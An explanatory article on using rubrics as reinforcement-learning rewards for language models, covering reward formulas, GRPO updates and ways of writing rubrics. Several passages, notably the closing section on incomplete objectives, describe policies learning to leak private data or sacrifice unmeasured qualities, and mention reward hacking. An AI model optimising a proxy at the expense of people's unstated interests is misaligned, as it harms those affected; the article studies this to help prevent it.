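# Writing and auditing rubrics used as rewards for language models

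## How a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight showing how much each criterion counts. The idea comes from education, where a rubric helps two teachers give the same essay similar grades. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. They require a rubric's criteria to be explicit and clearly structured, to divide quality into independent units, and to allow someone else to repeat the check.

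Developers first used such lists to evaluate finished models. They now also use them to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. When the reward comes from a rubric, an answer earns credit only for what is on the list. If the list omits a patient's privacy or fairness between two job applicants, an answer earns nothing for respecting it, however much the developers care about it.

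Some tasks don't need a rubric because a program can check the answer, by comparing the solution to a mathematics problem with the correct one or by running tests on a piece of code. But a request for advice about a sick child has no answer key. Many different replies would be acceptable, and a factually correct one can still be badly incomplete or cold. The usual workaround was a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need large numbers of these comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length, formatting and the habits of particular annotators. A rubric replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with several narrower questions, which another language model, the judge, can answer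 one at a time. An answer key is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion, of weight 1, that is met when the answer matches.

Suppose a manager pastes notes about an employee on sick leave into a chatbot and asks for a message to the team. The notes name the illness. The developer's rubric for this prompt has three criteria, and the model has produced two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
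|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the message | 5 | met | met |
| Says who takes over the work | 3 | met | not met |
| Has a warm, professional tone | 2 | met | met |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.7** |

Answer A also reveals the employee's diagnosis to the whole team. Answer B keeps it private but leaves out the handover. Most managers would rather send B and add a line about the handover, yet A gets the higher reward.

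### From verdicts to a reward

In a training step, the model being trained (the policy) writes a group of answers to one prompt, which differ because sampling is partly random. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt. The judge then checks each answer against the rubric's criteria. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) queries the judge separately for each criterion and gets back a yes or no with a short justification. With 16 answers and seven or eight criteria, a single prompt requires about 120 verdicts. Some designs allow partial credit. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to research questions on the web, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Judges make mistakes, and a wrong verdict directly affects the reward.

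Next, an aggregation rule turns the verdicts into one number. The common rule is a normalised weighted sum, here in the form that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, use:

$$R=\frac{w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_mv_m}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for one answer, $m$ is the number of criteria, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $v_j$ is 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 otherwise. Answer B therefore scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

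Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should have, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. For a fault, a verdict of 1 means the answer has it. If the developer adds a fourth criterion, "promises a return date that the notes do not give", with weight −4, an answer that meets the first three criteria and makes the promise scores (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. The denominator stays at 10 because it counts only positive weights, so a flawless answer still scores 1. An answer that makes the promise and meets none of the first three criteria scores −0.4.

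*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, but there are variants. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights and word faults as things to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer gains points for avoiding a fault instead of losing points for committing it. Other rules are not sums, such as a veto that cancels the reward when an answer fails one particular criterion.

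All these versions calculate the reward from the verdicts alone. No criterion in the manager's rubric mentions the diagnosis, so revealing it doesn't lower Answer A's reward.

### From a reward to a changed model

The reward still has to change the policy. Gunjal and colleagues, like many others who train on rubrics, do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The older standard algorithm trains an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

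$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the policy writes four messages for the manager, two like A and two like B. The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.85. Their standard deviation is 0.15 if it is calculated by dividing by the number of answers, as in *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training software agents. Each A-type answer then has an advantage of +1 and each B-type answer −1. The other common convention, dividing by one less than the number of answers, gives about ±0.87, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.

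The update makes the text of answers with positive advantages more probable and the text of answers with negative advantages less so. For each token (a word or part of a word) it maximises

$$\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from Answer A stops gaining from further increases once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, point out that this takes away an incentive and sets no hard limit on how far the model can move. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Then the next batch of prompts comes up and the cycle repeats. Gunjal and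 colleagues ran 300 such steps.

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. In the manager's case, the sentence about the handover raised Answer A's score by 0.3, but the sentence that reveals the diagnosis gets the same +1 advantage. A chance pairing like this would average out over many samples. But if answers that copy more of the notes are likelier both to mention the handover and to leak the illness, rewarding the mention also reinforces the leak. Wang and colleagues regard the single score per answer as the main inefficiency of rubric training, so they add an earlier stage in which a stronger teacher model, given the rubric, guides the policy token by token. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 0.583 to 0.673. The teacher uses the same rubric, though, so it has no more basis than the judge for penalising the leak.

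Only differences within the group matter. *CompoWorld* (2026), another paper on training agents, makes this visible by writing the advantage out criterion by criterion:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(b_{ij}-p_j)}{W(\sigma+\delta)}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the verdict on answer $i$ for criterion $j$, $p_j$ is the share of the group that meets the criterion, $W$ is the total weight, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All four of the manager's answers include the message and have the right tone, so $b_{ij}-p_j$ is zero for those two criteria. Half the group meets the handover criterion, so it contributes 3 × 0.5/10 = 0.15 for an A-type answer, and dividing by 0.15 gives the full advantage of +1. The criterion with the highest weight therefore has no effect on this update. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns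 nothing from that prompt. This is why the heart-focused study puts variation within the group first among the properties a useful reward needs.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. A group that splits evenly between 1.0 and 0.97 yields the same advantages of ±1 as the split between 1.0 and 0.7. All the answers in a group share one rubric, so the total weight in the reward formula's denominator also cancels out, apart from the effect of $\delta$. The choice between Wang's denominator and Gunjal's therefore affects the scores people read and compare, but hardly affects what the policy learns under GRPO.

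### General rubrics and rubrics for one prompt

The manager's rubric works for only one prompt, whereas a general rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. The best-known kind of general rubric is a constitution, a short set of principles on matters such as avoiding harm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the relation in terms of probability: a constitution is a prior over criteria, fixed before any prompt arrives, and a prompt-specific rubric is what that prior becomes once the prompt is known. On this view, the two are the same kind of object, but the prompt-specific rubric is based on more information.

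Rubrics vary widely in how specific their criteria are. Gunjal and colleagues tried a general rubric whose four criteria were that an answer be correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. Rezaei and colleagues give a much more specific example. For a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, one criterion, worth 9 points, is whether the answer mentions limewater turning milky. A judge can check that with little discretion but needs much more to decide whether an answer is "useful in practice", and two judges could reasonably disagree about it.

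The general rubric did worse in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who think generic criteria miss the requirements and typical mistakes of particular prompts. This is good evidence about answer quality in medicine and science, but weaker evidence against general rules as such, because the four criteria were broad and all about helpfulness. A general rule against passing on people's health details would have caught Answer A without anyone foreseeing this manager's request.

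### From Constitutional AI to Rubrics as Rewards

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes training a model to be harmless using about ten written principles and no human labels for harm. In the first phase, the model criticised and revised its own answers according to a principle, then learned from the revisions. In the second, a model used a principle to choose the better of two answers. These choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a preference model that supplied the reward. The principles therefore shaped the policy indirectly, through the preference model.

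Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, at OpenAI, cut out that intermediate step because they thought a reward model might lose part of the rules in learning them. They also found principles like Anthropic's too loose for detailed policy, since so much depends on what the model takes "harmful" to mean. Their rules break down into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology. A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates goes straight into the reward:

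$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{reward model}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ are mostly those probabilities. Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand; they fitted them to artificial answers whose correct ranking they knew. The rules concerned how a model should refuse or comply with risky requests, and they varied with the type of response a request called for, which places them somewhere between a constitution and a rubric for one prompt.

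In *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt has its own rubric, which supplies the whole reward. Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote the rubrics using a reference answer to each prompt, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model using the judge's rating from 1 to 10 as the reward. The judge was given the reference answer in some of these runs and no guidance in others.

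The best rubric method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10, so the judge decided how much each criterion counted. It beat the unguided rating by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The 28 per cent figure sometimes cited comes from the first version of the paper, which Gunjal and colleagues released in July 2025, and refers to a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Training with the weighted sum also improved the model. Gunjal and colleagues say this method is easier to interpret and control, but they call fixed weights brittle.

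The headline result makes the rubric format's contribution to the gain look clearer than it is. In a smaller experiment with HealthBench prompts, training on the unguided rating gave a score of 23.9 per cent, training on the rating with a reference answer gave 31.7, and training on rubrics written from reference answers gave 35.9. Showing the judge a reference answer, without a rubric, therefore produced roughly two thirds of the improvement. The gain also depended on the judge. With the smallest of the other judges tested, which had seven billion parameters, rubrics raised the score from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent, but with one twice that size they raised it only from 24.9 to 25.0.

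GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the main runs and also scored the final HealthBench answers, so some of the 31 per cent may come from the policy adapting to what this judge scores highly. This explains the GPQA-Diamond results less well, because those questions have an answer key.

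## How rubrics are written

Gunjal and colleagues had models write their rubrics from reference answers. Other developers pay professionals to write them, merge drafts from several models, or derive rubrics from pairs of answers that someone has already ranked. Each method gives the writer different material to look at, and if that material doesn't make the writer think of a requirement, the reward probably won't account for it.

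### Experts

Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation in HealthBench. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) notes that datasets of this kind can require hundreds of physicians. The detail seems worthwhile, since *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that the fine-grained ones were best for distinguishing between answers.

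*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, written by 38 professionals from eight countries. Each professional first wrote a task of the kind they might give a junior colleague, then wrote 15 to 60 criteria for it, and then checked three models' answers against those criteria. Every criterion needed a justification and an importance rating. A reviewer had to approve each stage, and reviewers marked 41.4 per cent of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. The rules banned using language models at any stage. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, including inventing it and scoring the answers. The total of 7,347 verdicts on the three models' answers works out at about 31 criteria per task.

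Expert rubrics can also be much shorter. ResearcherBench tests systems that research questions on the web. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that experienced AI researchers wrote 931 criteria for the benchmark's 65 questions, or about 14 each. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

Experts also apply standards that they have never written down. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to recover these standards from the comments reviewers leave on drafts. A model infers a first rubric from the comments, uses it to predict what the reviewer would write about other passages, and revises the criteria behind the wrong predictions. Each criterion specifies when it applies, what concern to raise and its limits, with examples. Across nine tasks, the predictions' average score for matching the actual comments rose from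 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. But the largest gains came from tasks in which a model had generated the comments from an existing rubric, so the standards were already written down. With real reviewers, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays.

### A model working from the prompt

The simplest method is to show a model the prompt and ask it for criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can be worse than having no rubric. The test used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the better of two answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o picked correctly 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 per cent of the time with rubrics it had written from the prompt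 alone. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, fell from 57.4 to 41.5 per cent. Ties may explain part of the drop, because both answers often meet generic criteria and so get the same score.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 66.8 per cent when the model saw eight sample answers before writing the rubric. But on a second test, of human preferences, GPT-4o scored 64.7 per cent with such rubrics and 67.1 without any, and Llama did slightly worse with them on both tests. Shen and colleagues got better results by splitting broad criteria. Whenever more than two of the eight answers met a criterion, the model broke it into narrower ones. The procedure then discarded duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3 per cent once the weights also allowed for overlap between criteria.

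*Rubricon* uses a longer sequence of steps. A model writes five draft rubrics from the prompt, some sample answers and any notes from experts. A judge then checks every criterion against five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, which gives each criterion $c$ an "edge":

$$e(c)=\text{share of strong answers that meet }c\;-\;\text{share of weak answers that meet }c$$

The draft with the highest average edge becomes the base. The model adds useful criteria from the other four drafts and any explicit request in the prompt that the base doesn't cover. It also writes deliberately bad answers, has a separate reviewer model identify their faults, and adds a criterion for any fault the rubric doesn't cover. It then writes an answer designed to satisfy every criterion and identifies what a good answer would still need. The last step deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those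 that an evasive answer could meet. The average rubric grows from about 21 criteria to 31, then shrinks to 27.

### Several models at scale

Training needs rubrics for thousands of prompts. At the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, Li, Zhao and colleagues (*RubricHub*, 2026) produced about 110,000 rubrics in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. For each prompt, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each drafted a rubric using a sample answer and a set of rules for good criteria. A model merged the drafts, removing repeats and resolving conflicts. It then compared two of the best answers available and added criteria for whatever made an answer exceptional. In this step, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about a particular edge case and how long the code takes to handle it. Rubrics for writing and medicine ended up with more than 30 criteria on average,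 although the team's checklist recommends at most 25.

Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from successive versions of this procedure. Training on rubrics that one model wrote from a plain request gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Adding sample answers and writing rules raised the score to 63.8, merging drafts raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. They also wrote new rubrics for the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues. Training on these gave a score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the original rubrics.

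Li and colleagues kept only criteria with positive weights because adding criteria that subtract points for faults lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. However, this choice removed the most direct way to penalise a harmful addition to an otherwise good answer.

### Pairs of better and worse answers

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model explains the preference as a list of criteria. Some are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are broader principles, such as sound reasoning. The model then uses this rubric to choose between the two answers, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the model chooses the rejected one. They use the remaining examples to train a small model that writes rubrics from the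 prompt alone. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) does not use existing preferences. It refines a rubric for a single prompt using pairs of answers that a model writes for the purpose.

Which pairs should the writer compare? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue for pairs in which both answers are already excellent. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, carried to its optimum, multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.2$, this factor is about twelve times larger for an answer with reward 1 than for one with reward 0.5. If the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true quality after training is

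$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers whose reward is $u$. The exponential makes errors near the top of the scale expensive and errors near the bottom almost harmless.

One method begins with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt. In each round, the current rubric scores a pool of answers, and GPT-4.1 examines the two highest-scoring ones and adds or sharpens criteria to tell them apart. When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on medical prompts with the initial rubrics, its answers beat those of a stronger reference model 21.7 per cent of the time. The win rate was 22.4 per cent after one round of refinement on a pair of good answers, 26.5 per cent after one round on a pair of excellent answers, and 34.4 per cent after four rounds on a varied pool of 16 excellent answers. GPT-4.1 also picked the winners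 in these comparisons, so the HealthBench scores, which rose from 0.300 to 0.351, are better evidence.

Pairs of answers can also yield a general rubric. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked a model to list 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each of 1,000 pairs. On one dataset, repeated grouping and rewriting reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711. Forty of the 711 each drew on at least ten of the original candidates, and the final rubric kept 20. A requirement that matters in only a few pairs is unlikely to reach the final rubric, however serious it is.

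### What makes a criterion usable

Vague criteria can also let bad answers through. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a rubric asks for an answer to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a customer 60 days to return an item when the shop's policy allows 30. Roy and colleagues therefore ask three language models whether each criterion has five properties, and take the majority verdict on each property.

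Suppose the developer in the sick-leave example notices that the diagnosis was leaked and adds this criterion: "Is warm and respects the employee's privacy without leaving out anything in the notes, so that the employee feels comfortable." This criterion fails all five checks. The table fixes one fault per row.

| Property | Meaning | Fault | Wording after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Measures one behaviour | Combines tone with privacy | "Respects the employee's privacy without leaving out anything in the notes, so that the employee feels comfortable" |
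| Consistent | Its conditions don't contradict each other | The notes name the illness, so no message can do both | "Respects the employee's privacy, so that the employee feels comfortable" |
| Observable | The prompt, the answer and any supplied context are enough to decide it | None of them shows how the employee feels | "Respects the employee's privacy" |
| Concrete enough to apply | A judge can tell what earns a high or a low score | Judges may differ on what respect requires | "Names no illness, symptom or treatment of the employee" |
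| Clear in scope | States where it applies | Would also penalise a private reply to the employee | "In a message to colleagues, names no illness, symptom or treatment of the employee, unless the notes record consent" |

The final wording works only if the judge can see the notes. In *Rubricon* and *ProfBench*, the judge receives the answer and one criterion but not the prompt, so it couldn't check the notes for consent. A developer using that setup would read the notes first and, if they record no consent, delete the last clause.

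These checks examine one criterion at a time. The manager's original three criteria could pass every check after minor edits, and the rubric would still have no criterion for the diagnosis.

### Machine-written and human-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, selected to be hard. In many pairs the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria. Each of seven judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written and with the human rubric. The table gives the accuracy of four of the judges in per cent.

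| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. More computation didn't improve results with the judges' own rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. The gap between human and machine-written rubrics was widest on the roughly 80 safety pairs. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 25 to 29 per cent of these pairs with machine-written rubrics and in 89 to 91 per cent with human ones.

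Two cases show what the model-written rubrics missed. One user asked for a program that would convert every possible query from one database language to another. The human-written rubric required the answer to state that this is unrealistic and specify which queries the program would handle. The model-written rubric didn't question the request and required particular software libraries, so it favoured a program falsely presented as handling every query. Another user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model-written one rewarded a calculation that used an invented rate. In both cases, as with the employee's privacy, the missing criterion concerned something the user hadn't thought to ask for.

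The gap may not be the same size on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that automatic judges tend to get wrong. Better methods still have not closed it on these pairs. In October 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues ran *Rubricon* on the same benchmark and reached 59.8 per cent, counting only pairs whose scores differed clearly.

*Rubricon* also tests whether machine-written rubrics rank answers as expert rubrics do. Eight recent models answered each task in four benchmarks, and each rubric ranked the eight answers. The rankings from *Rubricon*'s rubrics had an average correlation of 0.428 with the experts' (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), higher than any other automatic method in the comparison. On HealthBench the correlation was 0.388. Two experts writing separately wouldn't reach 1 either, particularly when all eight answers are fairly good, so these numbers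 don't measure how much of the disagreement comes from using machine-written rubrics.

Automatically generated rubrics sometimes do better than human-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for questions about scientific literature. Rubrics from its own automated procedure won 70 per cent of their matches, those a model wrote from its general knowledge won 40 per cent, and human-written ones won 28 per cent. Expert rubrics can also be faulty. Tkachenko and colleagues left out *ProfBench*'s chemistry tasks because they found vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. They also found that the answers physicians had written for HealthBench did not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. Either the physicians' answers were incomplete or their rubrics asked for more than a good doctor would write.

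Machine-written rubrics can improve a model as judged by experts' criteria. Training on *Rubricon*'s rubrics raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria by 20.5 per cent in relative terms. But this result covers only the qualities that the physicians listed.

### Who chooses the criteria

A rubric written by experts reflects the priorities of their profession. In *ProfBench*, 62.9 per cent of the criteria concern reasoning, 34.1 per cent the retrieval of information and 3.0 per cent style. These priorities are sensible for judging an investment memo, but no category covers the people the memo might affect. The choice of experts therefore matters, because a physician and a patients' advocate could both write well-formed criteria for the same conversation and produce different rewards.

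When a model writes the rubric, its priorities come from the model's earlier training and the instructions in the developer's request. When the rubric is derived from preference pairs, they come from the people or models that ranked the answers. For its medical and science prompts, *OpenRubrics* used two reward models to rank answers written by other language models. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, warn that criteria derived from preferences can reflect the leanings of particular annotators or models. Filtering adds another judgement, because discarding criteria that a weaker model meets more often than a stronger one assumes that the stronger model's behaviour is better in every respect.

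Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, put some of these choices into a document they call a meta-rubric. It sets out how the model should write criteria, which ones to put first and which failures are never acceptable. Experts write the first version. A program then tries adding, deleting and changing principles, and keeps the versions that agree best with about 2,000 human preferences. Specialists can then study the errors in their own field and edit the principles for that field by hand. The document makes the priorities easier to inspect and dispute. But the automatic search depends on the preference data, so it could delete a principle that the people who ranked the answers didn't care about.

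The main argument for letting models write rubrics is that people would take too long. At ten hours each, *RubricHub*'s 110,000 rubrics would take one person more than 500 years of full-time work. Models can also compare dozens of answers to a prompt and pick out small differences, which is tedious for a person, and they can rewrite a whole collection when a developer finds a fault in it. The main argument against is that the rubric writer, the judge and the policy may all be language models with similar training. If all three overlook the same requirement, nothing in the training run will reveal it. The *RubricBench* cases suggest that unstated requirements are the most likely to be missed.

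Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve machine-written rubrics, which they say still saves a great deal of time. Reviewing is probably better at catching bad criteria than missing ones, because a reviewer reading a long list of plausible criteria has little reason to think of others. Experts may do better to write a few essential requirements before seeing the model's draft. Even a short human list can help. In *RubricBench*, Gemini-3-Flash reached an accuracy of 75.4 per cent with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, against 58.0 with the full rubric it had written for itself.

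## What training does to qualities the rubric leaves out

The manager's rubric has no criterion for privacy, so the reward has no term for it. Training can still change how often the policy protects the employee's privacy, because each update makes whole answers more or less likely, and every answer either reveals the diagnosis or doesn't. The direction of the change depends on whether the answers that score well on the rubric's other criteria tend to reveal it.

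### How the reward moves a quality it does not measure

Take the group with two answers like A and two like B again, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.7 and advantages of +1 and −1. To follow an omitted quality through the update, give each answer a mark $z_i$, which is 1 if the answer has the quality and 0 if it lacks it. The group's push on that quality is the average of advantage times mark:

$$\text{push}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat A_i\,z_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,R)}{\sigma}$$

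Here $n$ is the number of answers. The covariance is positive when answers with the quality tend to earn above-average rewards and negative when they tend to earn less. Three qualities that the manager's rubric omits might look like this:

| Omitted quality | A | A | B | B | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the diagnosis private | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Says whom to contact with questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
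| Has no spelling mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a small update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{0.1\hat A_i}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The share of answers that keep the diagnosis private falls from 50 to 45 per cent, although no criterion mentions privacy. Contact details become more common because messages that explain the handover also tend to include them. Spelling has no link to the reward, so it changes only by chance. In a group of 16 answers, half of them free of mistakes, this produces a push of about 0.125 in either direction, and these pushes largely cancel out over many prompts.

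Like the advantage, the push splits up by criterion:

$$\text{push}(z)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,v_j)}{W\sigma}$$

For privacy, only the handover criterion contributes, with 3 × (−0.25)/(10 × 0.15) = −0.5. A quality on the list also gets its own term, its weight times its variance, but terms from other criteria can outweigh it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during training.

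The push also depends on variation among the answers. If every sampled answer leaks the diagnosis, the reward can't favour one that doesn't. Suppose instead that half of the policy's answers mention the handover, and that 20 per cent of those keep the diagnosis private, compared with 80 per cent of the rest. Overall, 50 per cent of answers keep it private. If training only replaces answers that omit the handover with answers like those that mention it, that share falls to 20 per cent. All the answers then earn 1.0 and the push disappears. An ideal message, with the handover and without the diagnosis, also earns 1.0, so the reward doesn't favour it over Answer A.

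A developer can estimate this endpoint before training by sampling answers from the starting model and checking how many of the highest-scoring ones have the omitted quality. The estimate is rough because an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others, and a policy late in training may produce answers that the starting model almost never did.

### Theories of incomplete objectives

Economists have studied this problem in employment. An employer can pay a worker for units produced but may be unable to measure how well the worker looks after the machines. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers paid this way shift their effort toward the measurable tasks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI.

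The shift isn't inevitable. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it cheaper, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. In a simple version, a worker earns $w$ for each unit of effort $e_1$ on the measured task and cares enough about the unmeasured one to value each unit of effort $e_2$ at $m$. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

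$$w e_1+m e_2-\tfrac12 e_1^2-\tfrac12 e_2^2-\gamma e_1e_2$$

where $\gamma$, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. As long as both efforts are positive, the solution for the unmeasured task is

$$e_2=\frac{m-\gamma w}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With substitutes ($\gamma>0$), higher pay for the measured task reduces effort on the other task. If $m=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, doubling $w$ from 1 to 2 cuts $e_2$ from 0.67 to zero. With complements ($\gamma<0$), higher pay increases $e_2$, and when $\gamma=0$ it has no effect. These three outcomes match those in the table above. For a language model, the limited room in an answer takes the place of limited effort, and the behaviour it learned earlier plays a role similar to $m$.

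Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but a shared constraint limits how high the attributes can go together. Each attribute has a lower bound, and the system optimises its objective completely. Their first theorem states that if the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

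Their example is a content recommender with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An equal split puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of the first two raises each to about 7.07. If no attribute can go below zero, the other two fall to zero. The system's objective rises from 10 to 14.1, but total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

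The second theorem shows that completely optimising an incomplete objective can push the person's utility below any given level. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Rubric training meets these assumptions only in part. Completeness competes with conciseness, since each added fact takes up space. But an answer can explain a handover without revealing an illness, so privacy competes with the rewarded criterion only in the answers the policy happens to write. The theorems also assume that more of a mentioned attribute always raises the score, whereas a yes-or-no criterion adds nothing further once an answer meets it. And a few hundred training steps are far from complete optimisation. The theorems therefore describe where complete optimisation of a fixed list of criteria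 leads when qualities compete, but they don't predict how much of the omitted qualities a particular run will lose.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. In one, the system holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. In the other, the person keeps revising the objective to mention whichever attributes currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

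### What a penalty for drift can preserve

The KL penalty in GRPO's objective is a crude version of the first remedy. It applies to every change in the probabilities of the policy's text, because nobody has listed the qualities to hold constant. At the idealised optimum described in *Chasing the Tail*, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, so two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. An omitted quality is therefore exactly as common as before among answers with the same reward. Its overall rate also stays the same, and the penalty prevents the drift, unless the quality is linked to the reward. In that case, its rate changes as the policy moves toward higher-scoring answers.

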